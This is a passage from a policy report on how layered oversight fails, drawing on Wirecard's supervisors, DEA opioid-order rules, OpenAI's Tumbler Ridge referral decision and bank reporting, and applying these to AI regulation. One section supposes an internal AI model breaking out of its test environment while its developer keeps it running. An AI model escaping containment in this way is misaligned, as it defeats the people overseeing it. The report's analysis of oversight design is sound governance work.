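The cost of acting matters even more. With two watchers, the danger would go unanswered 64 percent of the time at a cost of 8 and 1 percent of the time at a cost of 1. A strict legal test for takeover works like a higher cost, because the regulator has to gather more evidence and risks losing in court.

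The game also has two lopsided solutions, in which one watcher always acts and the other never does. Either would protect the public every time, and lawmakers can choose between them by naming who is responsible. But the watchers may read the law differently, and if each believes the other is responsible, neither ever acts.

These results depend on strong assumptions: both watchers know that the danger is real, either can remove it alone, they stand to gain and lose the same amounts, and they decide at the same moment without consulting each other. Some of these assumptions held for Wirecard's supervisors in early 2017. Either could have started a new examination, though it would have taken time and caused friction with an admired company, and each had reason to leave it to the other.

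The game's other assumptions fit less well. Neither body knew that Wirecard was a fraud, and neither could have proved it alone. They also consulted each other, which contributed to the failure because BaFin took FREP's reply as evidence that nothing was wrong, and FREP later read BaFin's short-selling ban the same way. In the game, a watcher stays passive in the hope that someone else will act, but BaFin and FREP stayed passive partly because the other's behaviour reassured them. The 16 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often German supervision failed.

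The disagreement over fraud looks more like the case in which each supervisor thinks the other is responsible. Similarly, on the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, federal and Bavarian officials had still not settled which of them supervised the company for money laundering.

Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes a later version of the game in which the players observe each other and each must decide how long to wait before volunteering. The wait for KPMG fits this version, since FREP waited six months and BaFin knew it was waiting but did not object.

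### One tier since 2022

ESMA assumed in its recommendations that Germany would keep both tiers. In 2021 the German parliament instead passed a law to strengthen the integrity of financial markets, which abolished the first tier. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts. It no longer has to wait for a company to resist or for another body to make a mistake. It can also demand information from third parties, question witnesses, search premises with a court's permission, and tell the public about an examination before finishing it. The law also restricted share trading by BaFin's own staff, some of whom had traded Wirecard shares while working on the team that looked for market abuse.

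There is only limited evidence on how well this works. BaFin's annual report for 2024 gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations completed or discontinued | 42 | 46 |
| Prompted by specific suspicions | 10 | 5 |
| Ended with an error found | 15 | 10 |

BaFin also followed up 46 tips in 2024, looked closely at 37, and opened four examinations as a result. Under the old system it would have had to ask FREP to examine those four companies.

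BaFin examines fewer companies than FREP did. FREP carried out 80 to 100 full examinations a year among roughly 550 companies, or about one in six, while BaFin carried out 46 in 2024 among 447, or about one in ten. BaFin's examinations may be more thorough, or companies may simply face less scrutiny, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. It is also impossible to tell from them whether BaFin would catch another Wirecard, because frauds on that scale are too rare for a few years of figures to provide a test.

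Merging the tiers also removes the chance that one supervisor catches what the other misses. If one supervisor notices 70 percent of frauds, two that look independently would notice 91 percent, provided that each acts on what it finds. Germany gave up that possible gain, but FREP and BaFin had hardly been independent, since BaFin left the press analysis to FREP, and FREP relied on EY and then KPMG.

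### How AI oversight could develop the same fault

In AI, the first tier would be a developer's internal safety board or an outside evaluator invited by the developer. The same failure is most likely where a regulator must find fault with that body's work before it can examine the developer directly. The EU AI Act avoids this requirement, because the AI Office can question a developer without first faulting anyone else's review. But an office with a few dozen evaluators may still defer to a company's safety board to save time, and it would then repeat the board's mistakes.

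The risk grows if the regulator sees only the safety board's conclusions. An official who reads California's regular summaries, for example, cannot tell which risks the developer never assessed. Even a careful review can mislead. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, and a regulator that took it as clearing them would repeat BaFin's mistake with the 2014 accounts.

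Perhaps nobody will feel responsible for checking whether the developer's managers are misleading their own safety board. The board depends on those managers for access and may think the state should investigate any such suspicion. The regulator may assume that the board would have objected if anything were wrong. Confidentiality agreements could stop either from finding out what the other thinks.

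A regulator's decision can also reassure a safety board more than it should. When California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, it was interpreting a legal definition. A board could easily conclude that the incident was minor, much as FREP misread the short-selling ban. The number of public authorities in the United States adds to the problem, because their powers overlap and each may expect another to act.

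Some of this is easy to prevent. A regulator and a safety board can agree in writing who pursues which kind of suspicion, including suspicions about management. Whenever one of them relies on the other's review, it can ask what that review left out. If BaFin had asked this in 2017, FREP would have had to answer that it had not examined the Indian purchase and could not demand information about it because its examination was closed.

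## Reporting a danger and stopping it: opioid orders

American drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and ship them to pharmacies. A distributor can stop a dangerous delivery at once by keeping the pills in its warehouse, whereas Wirecard's supervisors would have needed months of investigation to stop the fraud. Federal rules also require distributors to report suspicious orders of opioid painkillers to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For years the industry and the agency disagreed about what else a distributor had to do after reporting an order.

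Distributors sent 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia over six years, while 1,728 people there died of overdoses of those two drugs, according to figures DeGette (2018) presented to a House hearing in *Combating the Opioid Epidemic*. That is more than 400 pills per resident. Truthdig's *Lawmakers Blame W. Va. Opioid Fiasco on Drug Distributors* reported that the town of Williamson, with 2,900 people, received 20.8 million opioid pills between 2006 and 2016. That is about 7,200 per resident, though the town's pharmacies may also have served people from elsewhere.

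### What the rules required

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled substances needs a DEA registration. This requirement is meant to keep the drugs in a closed system of registered people and companies. The DEA calls it diversion when drugs leave that system for the black market.

A DEA regulation requires distributors to run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and to tell the local DEA office when they find one. Suspicious orders include unusually large or frequent orders and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. When the DEA decides whether a distributor may keep its registration, the Act also directs it to consider whether the company maintains "effective controls" against diversion.

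The regulation on suspicious orders contains no instruction about shipping, so a distributor could read it as requiring only a report. The DEA based the duty to withhold shipments on the broader phrase about effective controls.

### The letters of 2006 and 2007

The DEA began a programme in 2005 to teach distributors about these duties, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. In September 2006 it wrote to every registered distributor in the country, telling them that reporting was required "in addition to, and not in lieu of," effective controls, and that they had to exercise due diligence to avoid filling suspicious orders that might be diverted (DEA, 2006). They could not "turn a blind eye" just because a pharmacy had a valid registration. The agency suggested ten questions to ask a pharmacy, such as what share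 of its business came from controlled drugs and whether it filled prescriptions that rested only on an online questionnaire.

The DEA then applied this view in a formal decision, *Southwood Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Revocation of Registration* (2007). The agency had accused Southwood of sending large quantities of hydrocodone to five internet pharmacies.

A second letter, in December 2007, was blunter about companies that reported suspicious orders and then shipped them. The DEA (2007) warned that companies that routinely did this, without first establishing that the drugs were not being diverted, "may be failing to maintain effective controls" and could lose their registrations. It also rejected monthly lists of "excessive purchases", which some companies evidently treated as suspicious order reports. Such a list covers completed sales, so even an official who read it the same day could not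 have stopped the shipments.

The same letter gave the industry a reasonable grievance. In it, the DEA said that it did not approve any particular reporting system and that companies should no longer treat its past statements, "whether implicit or explicit", as approval. A company that had shown its system to a DEA official and heard no objection could no longer rely on that. Lawyers writing for the FDA Law Blog later complained that the agency had developed its view through conference talks, settlements and individual decisions. This approach let the agency avoid the public consultation that a new regulation would have required, and left companies unsure of their obligations.

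### Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA

The dispute reached a federal appeals court in 2017. Masters Pharmaceutical, a distributor, had paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges that it had failed to report suspicious hydrocodone orders. As part of the settlement, it built a new system in which a computer program held any order that took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months, or that was unusual in frequency or timing. Employees then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently, and get a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month. If they could not clear the order, they were supposed to report it and refuse to fill it.

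The system was well designed, but Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, describes hundreds of times when employees neither reported a held order nor investigated it properly. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying that it served two small nursing homes, and Masters did not even record their names. Employees often noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", then shipped it without telling the DEA. They also deleted some held orders, and reduced others until they looked normal, then shipped them.

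The DEA revoked Masters' registration, and the court upheld the decision. Pillard wrote for the court that the agency expected a distributor that had reported a suspicious order to either decline to ship it or investigate. The distributor may ship the order only if it can determine that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

The court did not decide whether the DEA could impose that rule. Masters argued that the agency had invented the shipping requirement in the Southwood decision and expanded it in this one, without public consultation. Pillard replied that the revocation rested entirely on the failure to report, so the agency's reading of the shipping requirement did not affect the result. The case is therefore much better authority on what a distributor must report than on what it must withhold. Masters was also an odd company to test the question, since it had mostly shipped without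 reporting at all. Hull (2018), who had helped represent Masters, wrote in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry was still complaining afterwards about the lack of clarification.

### What happened to the reports

A company that reported an order and shipped it might at least have expected the DEA to look into the pharmacy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) examined what the agency had done with such reports.

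In 2008 the DEA created a central database for suspicious order reports. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report such orders, but the database held reports from only eight of them. All eight had broken the rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. The others sent their reports to local offices, as the regulation required, and nobody passed these on to the database. When the inspector general's staff asked for the reports at several local offices, employees could not find them and did not know they were supposed to keep them. Local staff did not get access to the database, which one manager called a "joke", until 2017.

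Eight is a count of companies, so it does not show what share of all reports or pills the database covered. Local offices may also have acted on some reports before losing them. The inspector general notes that most major cases against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on suspicious order reports, or on their absence. But the DEA could not compare reports it could not find, so it would have had trouble noticing when several distributors had each reported the same pharmacy. It had lost serious and trivial reports alike, which is a different problem from receiving so many reports that the serious ones are overlooked.

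The DEA's second source was the sales reports that manufacturers and distributors of the most tightly controlled drugs must send it. With these it could in principle add up what a pharmacy bought from all its suppliers, which no distributor could do. But the data arrived late. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, and the DEA waited for a full year's figures before it drew up lists of targets, so it would not identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. The data also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol.

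The DEA also sets the national limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. It raised the oxycodone limit from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and made its first large cut, of about a quarter, in 2017.

The majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reached a similar conclusion about West Virginia in *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018). According to the Bangor Daily News (2018), they found that distributors had failed to question suspicious activity or properly monitor how many painkillers each pharmacy received, and that the DEA had also failed to stop the flow.

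### Suspension orders and the 2016 law

The DEA had two main orders it could use to stop a company or a doctor. An *order to show cause* starts proceedings to revoke a registration, but the recipient can keep operating until they end. The proceedings can take years. The DEA issued its second such order against Masters in August 2013 and published its decision in September 2015. An *immediate suspension order* takes effect at once. The inspector general called it the agency's strongest enforcement tool and found that its use had fallen sharply.

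| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |
| 2018 | 20 | 71 |
| 2019 (to 12 September) | 28 | 72 |

The last two rows come from the DEA's reply to the review. All the figures include doctors and pharmacies as well as distributors.

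In April 2016 Congress made suspensions harder to obtain by passing the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The DEA already had to show an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", but the law had not defined the phrase. The Act defined it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur unless the agency suspends the registration. The threat must also arise from the registrant's failure to control diversion or meet its other obligations.

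The table shows that the law cannot have caused the original collapse, which came three years earlier, although Hull records critics saying that it had hampered the DEA. The inspector general heard several other explanations. In 2012 a judge temporarily blocked a suspension of Cardinal Health, one of the country's large distributors, because the DEA had not presented enough evidence, and one manager said that suspensions slowed after that. The agency's lawyers and investigators also got on badly, and a former acting head called their relationship "toxic". The DEA thought the review made too much of this, and pointed to falling prescriptions and the end of a large operation against Florida pain clinics.

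Florida accounts for only part of the drop. Of the 142 suspensions from 2010 to 2012, 65 were in Florida, which leaves about 26 a year elsewhere. Over the next five years, the rest of the country averaged about eight a year.

It is harder to judge whether the law made matters worse after 2016. Robert Patterson, the former acting head, thought its only real effect was to make investigators bring their evidence quickly, because harm from a year earlier would no longer count as an immediate threat. Suspensions then rose to 20 in 2018 and 28 in 2019, so the new test did not make them impossible. But these totals do not show how many cases investigators never brought. The test may also protect distributors more than doctors, because a doctor may hand pills directly to an addict, while a distributor's lawyers can point to the pharmacy and the prescriber between the distributor and an overdose.

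### Whose job it was to stop the pills

Distributors argued that they did not create the demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which were dispensing what licensed doctors had prescribed. The chairman of the House subcommittee answered that the law also required them to know their customers, and that in West Virginia the volume of drugs alone should have worried them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018).

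Drug companies facing lawsuits also pointed out that the DEA had permitted the amounts they produced (Axios, *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production*, 2019). This is a fair criticism of the DEA but a poor defence for a distributor, because a particular pharmacy's order can be illegitimate even when national production is within the limit.

The DEA argued in its defence that only a tiny fraction of its more than 1.8 million registrants broke the law, and that it had removed about 900 registrations a year for eight years. In its reply to the inspector general, it also cited $194 million in civil penalties in 2017, more than in the previous seven years combined. That is a respectable total for one year, but it also means the agency had collected little while shipments were at their height.

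Both defences treat responsibility as a single thing that someone either has or lacks. For a suspicious order, it helps to distinguish who knows about it, who can stop it and who must stop it.

| | Distributor | DEA |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the order | Yes | Only if someone reads the report |
| Can stop the shipment | Yes, by declining the order | Only indirectly, by suspending a registration |
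| Must stop it, if the only duty is to report | No | No |
| Must stop it, on the DEA's reading | Yes, unless an investigation clears the order | No |

A report changes only the first row. The distributor can stop the shipment as easily after filing the report as before, and the DEA still has no quick way to block a single order. But reporting can make people feel less responsible. A manager who has reported a bad order may feel that it is now the authorities' problem, and can still earn the sale. If reporting is all the law requires, nobody has to stop the pills, and the distributor, the only party that easily could, has a financial reason to send them.

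Withholding drugs without reporting the order is also inadequate. When Masters' employees cut an order down to a normal size, they may have reduced the amount of oxycodone on the street, as Pillard acknowledged. But the DEA got no warning about the pharmacy, which could try another distributor for the rest.

### The changes of 2018

Congress dealt with much of the reporting problem in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act. The act defined a suspicious order in statute and gave the DEA a year to set up a central database for reports from every registrant. The DEA must also give distributors anonymised sales data every quarter, and distributors must review it. The data lets them see more than their own share of a pharmacy's purchases. The Justice Department must send the states with the worst opioid abuse a report on distribution patterns every six months, and must tell Congress whether it looks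 for pharmacies that spread their orders among several suppliers.

These changes make it more likely that someone will read and understand a report, but they do less to settle who must hold the shipment. The Act introduced civil and criminal penalties for failing to report suspicious opioid orders or to maintain effective controls, so a distributor that reports an order and ships it anyway now risks more if a court accepts the DEA's reading. In a 2019 review, the inspector general treated that reading as settled law, stating that a company must not fill an order it has found to be suspicious. The review came too early to measure what the Act achieved.

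### An AI developer that reports and carries on

Suppose a developer finds that a model it uses internally has broken out of a test environment. The developer reports this to the state the same day but leaves the model running. Like the opioid distributor, it can stop the danger immediately but has commercial reasons not to. The official who receives the report may not have the power to intervene.

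American state law mostly does not require a developer that reports a danger to stop it. California's reporting section does not require the developer to pause the model, and the deadlines in New York and Illinois apply only to the report. A developer may have promised in its safety framework to pause, but how much protection that offers depends on how well the promise can be enforced.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the DEA's position, because its duty to reduce systemic risks applies alongside the duty to report. But the Act does not require developers of the most capable models to stop using a model while officials consider a report. Article 26 does require a pause for what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. An organisation with reason to think that such a system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

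Legislators could adapt the DEA's rule for frontier models. After reporting a dangerous finding, a developer would have to either suspend the affected use or investigate and record why it was safe to continue. The suspension could be narrow, just as a distributor can hold one order without closing its warehouse. The developer might also need the same model to investigate what went wrong. The rule's weakness is that the developer would decide for itself whether it was safe to continue. Masters had a written procedure for clearing suspicious orders, but its employees accepted almost any explanation that let them ship. An official would need to be able to inspect the developer's reasons while the model could still be stopped.

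## How strong a warning sign must be before it is passed on

A company that reads alarming messages from a user has to guess what that person will do, while a drug distributor that reports a suspicious order at least knows what the pharmacy ordered. People can get hurt if the company guesses wrong in either direction. In June 2025, OpenAI had to make such a guess about a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

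### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees looked at the posts (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026). Employees considered alerting the Canadian police but concluded that the messages did not show an imminent risk (Osman, 2026).

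OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

On 10 February, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI went to the police afterwards, The Associated Press (2026) reported. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found that she had also used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who come back.

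The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent in June. Imminence is a sensible test for someone who can keep watching. But a company that bans a user expects to see no more messages that could show the danger getting closer, so the day of the ban is usually its last good opportunity to tell anyone.

In September British Columbia sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is the national police force. The claim may be true but is hard to prove. According to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, the police already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and firearms in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. A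 call would have given the police one more reason for concern, in addition to those they already had.

### OpenAI's new criteria and Canada's bill

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Some months earlier, the company had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing, and made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

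OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed. The new criteria may have been in force before the shooting, in which case OpenAI had a standard under which it would have called the police but evidently did not apply it to this old ban. In March, AI minister Evan Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). Any company that lowers its threshold ought to reassess its past flags without being asked.

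*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the policy that OpenAI published in April. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the messages in context. They send the more serious cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company used almost the same words to explain why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge account. The threshold has moved but its published wording has barely changed, so an outsider cannot tell how far it moved.

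British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called O'Leary's letter "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, according to The Logic. The federal government's answer was Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced in June. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and three of its provisions bear on threats of violence:

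- The commission must issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it.
- Chatbot operators must publish safety plans that cover their criteria for contacting the police, "if any", and how many times they did so.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.

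None of these requires a company to call the police. The guidelines would be advice. The bill also lets the government make regulations for cases where a user expresses such an intention, and these could conceivably go further. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the transparency duty concerns policies and statistics and does not oblige an operator to report an incident. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

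The guidelines would still set a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), they concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, even if the risk is not imminent. The Tumbler Ridge messages could easily have met this threshold, but a great many other messages could too.

Parliament has not passed the bill. In early December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left, and amendments were to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to come into force even if the bill passes quickly.

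### Missed cases and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more dangerous people but also sends the police to more harmless ones. Because very few users are dangerous, the additional harmless people can far outnumber the additional dangerous ones.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company reviews 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who will commit serious violence, and can use either of two tests. The broad test catches 90 percent of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The strict test catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

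| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous accounts referred | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous accounts missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless accounts referred | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a referral is dangerous | 1 in 112 | 1 in 18 |

Even a 1 percent false alarm rate produces nearly 10,000 false referrals when it applies to nearly a million harmless people. Moving from the strict test to the broad one catches 30 more dangerous users but adds about 9,000 false referrals, or 300 for each additional dangerous user caught. Many people would accept 300 false referrals to prevent a mass shooting, if every referral got a proper investigation.

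If the police can't investigate every referral, a broad test for passing on warning signs may reach fewer dangerous people than a strict one. Suppose the police can investigate 2,000 referrals and can't tell which are the most serious. Under the strict test, they investigate all 1,060 referrals and reach all 60 dangerous people among them. Under the broad test, they investigate 2,000 of about 10,090 referrals and reach about 18 dangerous people, even though more were referred. The broad test reaches more dangerous people than the strict one only if the police can investigate more than about 6,700 referrals.

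That result depends on the police choosing at random, which they would not do. They can check whether they have visited the address before or whether the person has a gun. Suppose a combination of such facts is 50 times as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones. The odds that a user referred under the broad test is dangerous start at about 90 to 10,000. Finding that combination raises them to about 4,500 to 10,000, or roughly a 31 percent chance. A message too vague to justify a referral by itself might therefore have meant a good deal to an officer who knew the household in Tumbler Ridge.

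The best argument for a lower threshold is that the company and the police each hold part of the evidence. But this argument works only if somebody can compare the two parts quickly and cheaply for every referral.

Better tests would also help, since they can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI's extra stage of investigation is an attempt at this. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. (The same exchange arises when a state decides which AI model incidents developers must report, although there are far fewer developers than chatbot users.)

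### Suspicious activity reports from banks

American banks have reported suspicious transactions in huge numbers for decades. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or is meant to evade the rules. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The law protects the bank from customers' lawsuits over the report, and a bank that fails to file can face a heavy penalty.

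Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled the effects of such one-sided incentives. In the model, a bank monitors transactions, privately judges how suspicious each one is, and decides which to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It cannot see what the bank saw, and it can fine the bank only when unreported money laundering comes to light.

The bank's choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, *d* the chance that the government later discovers it, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. In this simplified version, the bank files whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost of filing:

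*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*d* × *F*)

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 and the government discovers one in 20 unreported cases of money laundering. With a fine of $200,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being money laundering. A fine of $2 million lowers the threshold to 0.1 percent, and a fine of $20 million lowers it to 0.01 percent.

The bank has little reason to monitor or report if the fine is too small. If the fine is too large, the bank reports nearly everything, and the government learns no more than it would from a list of all transactions. Takáts compares this to the boy who cried wolf. Large penalties can make a company take its own rules seriously, but they can also make its reports worthless when it has a duty to report whatever it finds suspicious.

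Takáts suggested smaller fines and a fee for each report, which would raise *c* and make banks hold back the weakest cases. He argues that the model fits American experience, because filings rose steeply as enforcement toughened but money-laundering prosecutions did not keep pace. This is suggestive, but the terrorist attacks of September 2001 changed police priorities in the same period.

Filings have since grown much further. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its review of the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. Penalties have grown too. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls, including its failure to report suspicious activity. Other banks could easily see from this that reporting too little is more expensive than reporting too much.

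It is harder to say how many suspicious activity reports are useful. In 2017, 19 large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports, according to a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents such banks. Among the banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure omits reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. In a 2020 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from banks in their investigations.

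Both findings can be true because investigators mostly search the reports when they already have a suspect, and a weak report from three years ago may then show where the money went. But a warning about a possible shooting has to prompt someone to act before the attack, so it fails if it sits in a database until the police search for the attacker's name. Over-reporting is therefore likely to do more damage in AI referrals than in banking. A searchable police archive of disturbing chats, most of them harmless, would also be a serious intrusion in itself.

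In October 2025, FinCEN took a small step towards what Takáts recommended. It told banks that the rules do not require them to document a decision not to file a report, so leaving a weak case unreported takes slightly less work.

### Platform reports of child abuse material

American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to look for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards them to the police. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new way of bundling reports about the same viral image. By NCMEC's count, the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Meta's move to encrypt messages, which limits what the company can see, probably also reduced the total.

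*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including platform staff, NCMEC staff and police officers who receive the reports. Interviews are good for finding where a process breaks down, but they can't measure how often it does.

The researchers concluded that the officers, though overwhelmed by the volume of reports, struggled mainly because they could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single illegal image, with nothing to show which would lead nowhere and which would lead to a child the uploader was abusing.

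The researchers traced this to several causes. Many platforms left important fields blank or did not mark material that people had shared as a joke or out of outrage. NCMEC struggled to keep engineers who could earn more in industry, so its software improved slowly. Constitutional limits on searches caused further delay, because the police often needed a warrant to open a file that no platform employee had opened.

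This result is more troubling for AI companies than the banking figures. Software can match a known illegal image with few mistakes, and possessing the image is already a crime, whereas a violent chat is usually legal and may be fiction. If the police cannot rank reports of known images, they will find reports of violent chats even harder to rank, whatever the threshold for reporting.

A referral should explain what worried the reviewer, whether the user named a person or place, what the company knows about the user's location, and whether a human has read the messages. Bill C-34 asks its regulator to specify what information companies should send, and this may do more good than the guidelines on when to send it.

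### The case against a lower threshold

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues in an Epoch Times article that the bill's AI provisions threaten privacy. He says vague duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue will push companies to watch more conversations and send the police doubtful cases to be safe. He expects that people will then avoid asking chatbots about crime, extremism or their own mental health. He adds that the police may also receive private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

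Some of this already applies to OpenAI. Its software scans conversations regardless of the threshold for calling the police, which determines only what leaves the company. The bill also states that operators need not search proactively for harmful content. But Neilson has a point about the duty to interrupt, because a chatbot cannot break off a conversation about a planned killing unless something has first recognised it. The Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

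Neilson's argument about penalties is essentially the same as Takáts's, and CIGI applies it to any legal duty to report violent threats. The argument is weaker against the bill as drafted, which contains no penalty for failing to notify the police. The lawsuits create more pressure. By September OpenAI faced 37 claims over the shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. A user who receives an unnecessary police visit is much less likely to sue. A company in that position may greatly lower its threshold for notifying the police without any new law.

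A false referral can do lasting harm. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as abuse and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Falsely reporting someone as a potential mass shooter may be far more dangerous, especially if the person is in a mental-health crisis, because an officer would arrive expecting a shooter.

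The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Those models were simpler and had a different task, and today's models understand context much better. Still, neither OpenAI nor the bill offers a way to check whether referrals disproportionately affect particular groups.

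Defenders of a lower threshold can reply that police could respond to a referral without sending armed officers to someone's door. They could first check their own records or send a mental-health worker, and the company could share only the relevant messages. OpenAI was also planning to let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. Reducing the harm of each false alarm in these ways is the best reason to tolerate more false alarms, but the options don't help much if the police lack the staff to choose between them.

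The law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for openness about companies' practices rather than more reports to the police. Openness would let the public debate how strong a warning sign must be before it is reported, but someone would still have to set that threshold.

### Who should set the threshold

In 2025, OpenAI set its own threshold for passing on warning signs, without outside approval. A company knows best what its software can detect and how often its reviewers disagree. But other people bear most of the harm from false alarms and missed warnings, and after a tragedy the company's main worry may quickly shift from users' trust to lawsuits.

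The police know how many referrals they can handle and which details help, and only they can say what became of a referral. But a police force that sets the threshold decides how much private conversation it gets to read, and it will tend to remember a missed attack more vividly than many pointless visits. Canadian courts might also ask whether a company that follows police instructions is searching on the state's behalf.

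A legislature has the best claim to decide how many false alarms a society should accept to prevent one killing, because this is a question of values. Lawmakers and courts have answered similar questions for professionals. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure of otherwise privileged communications between a client and a lawyer's expert when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury. The court added that the sense of urgency could relate to some time in the future. On that reading, an attack several months away could still count as imminent.

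Copying such a test into AI law would not be enough, because a reviewer who has read a few messages can't apply it nearly as well as a psychiatrist who has interviewed the patient. A statute is also a poor place for details that need revision every few months. Bill C-34 sensibly has Parliament describe the kind of risk, a regulator write the guidelines after considering privacy and free expression, and companies apply them. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, wants the commission to be more independent (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*). That independence matters even more if a shooting has recently occurred under the government of the day.

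The bill's main weakness is that nobody would learn how well the threshold works. Operators would have to disclose how many times they notified the police, but not how many cases their reviewers considered and rejected. The safety plans also would not show how many referrals were false alarms, because only the police know that. The commission could ask for the first figure through regulations and arrange with the RCMP to collect the second. It could then at least replace the invented numbers in the illustration above with real ones.

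## When a company's safety promise can be enforced

An authority needs a law, an order or a contract to act on a broken safety promise. When AI developers first made most of their safety promises, nobody outside the company had a legal right to enforce them. OpenAI's 2025 rule on calling the police was one example.

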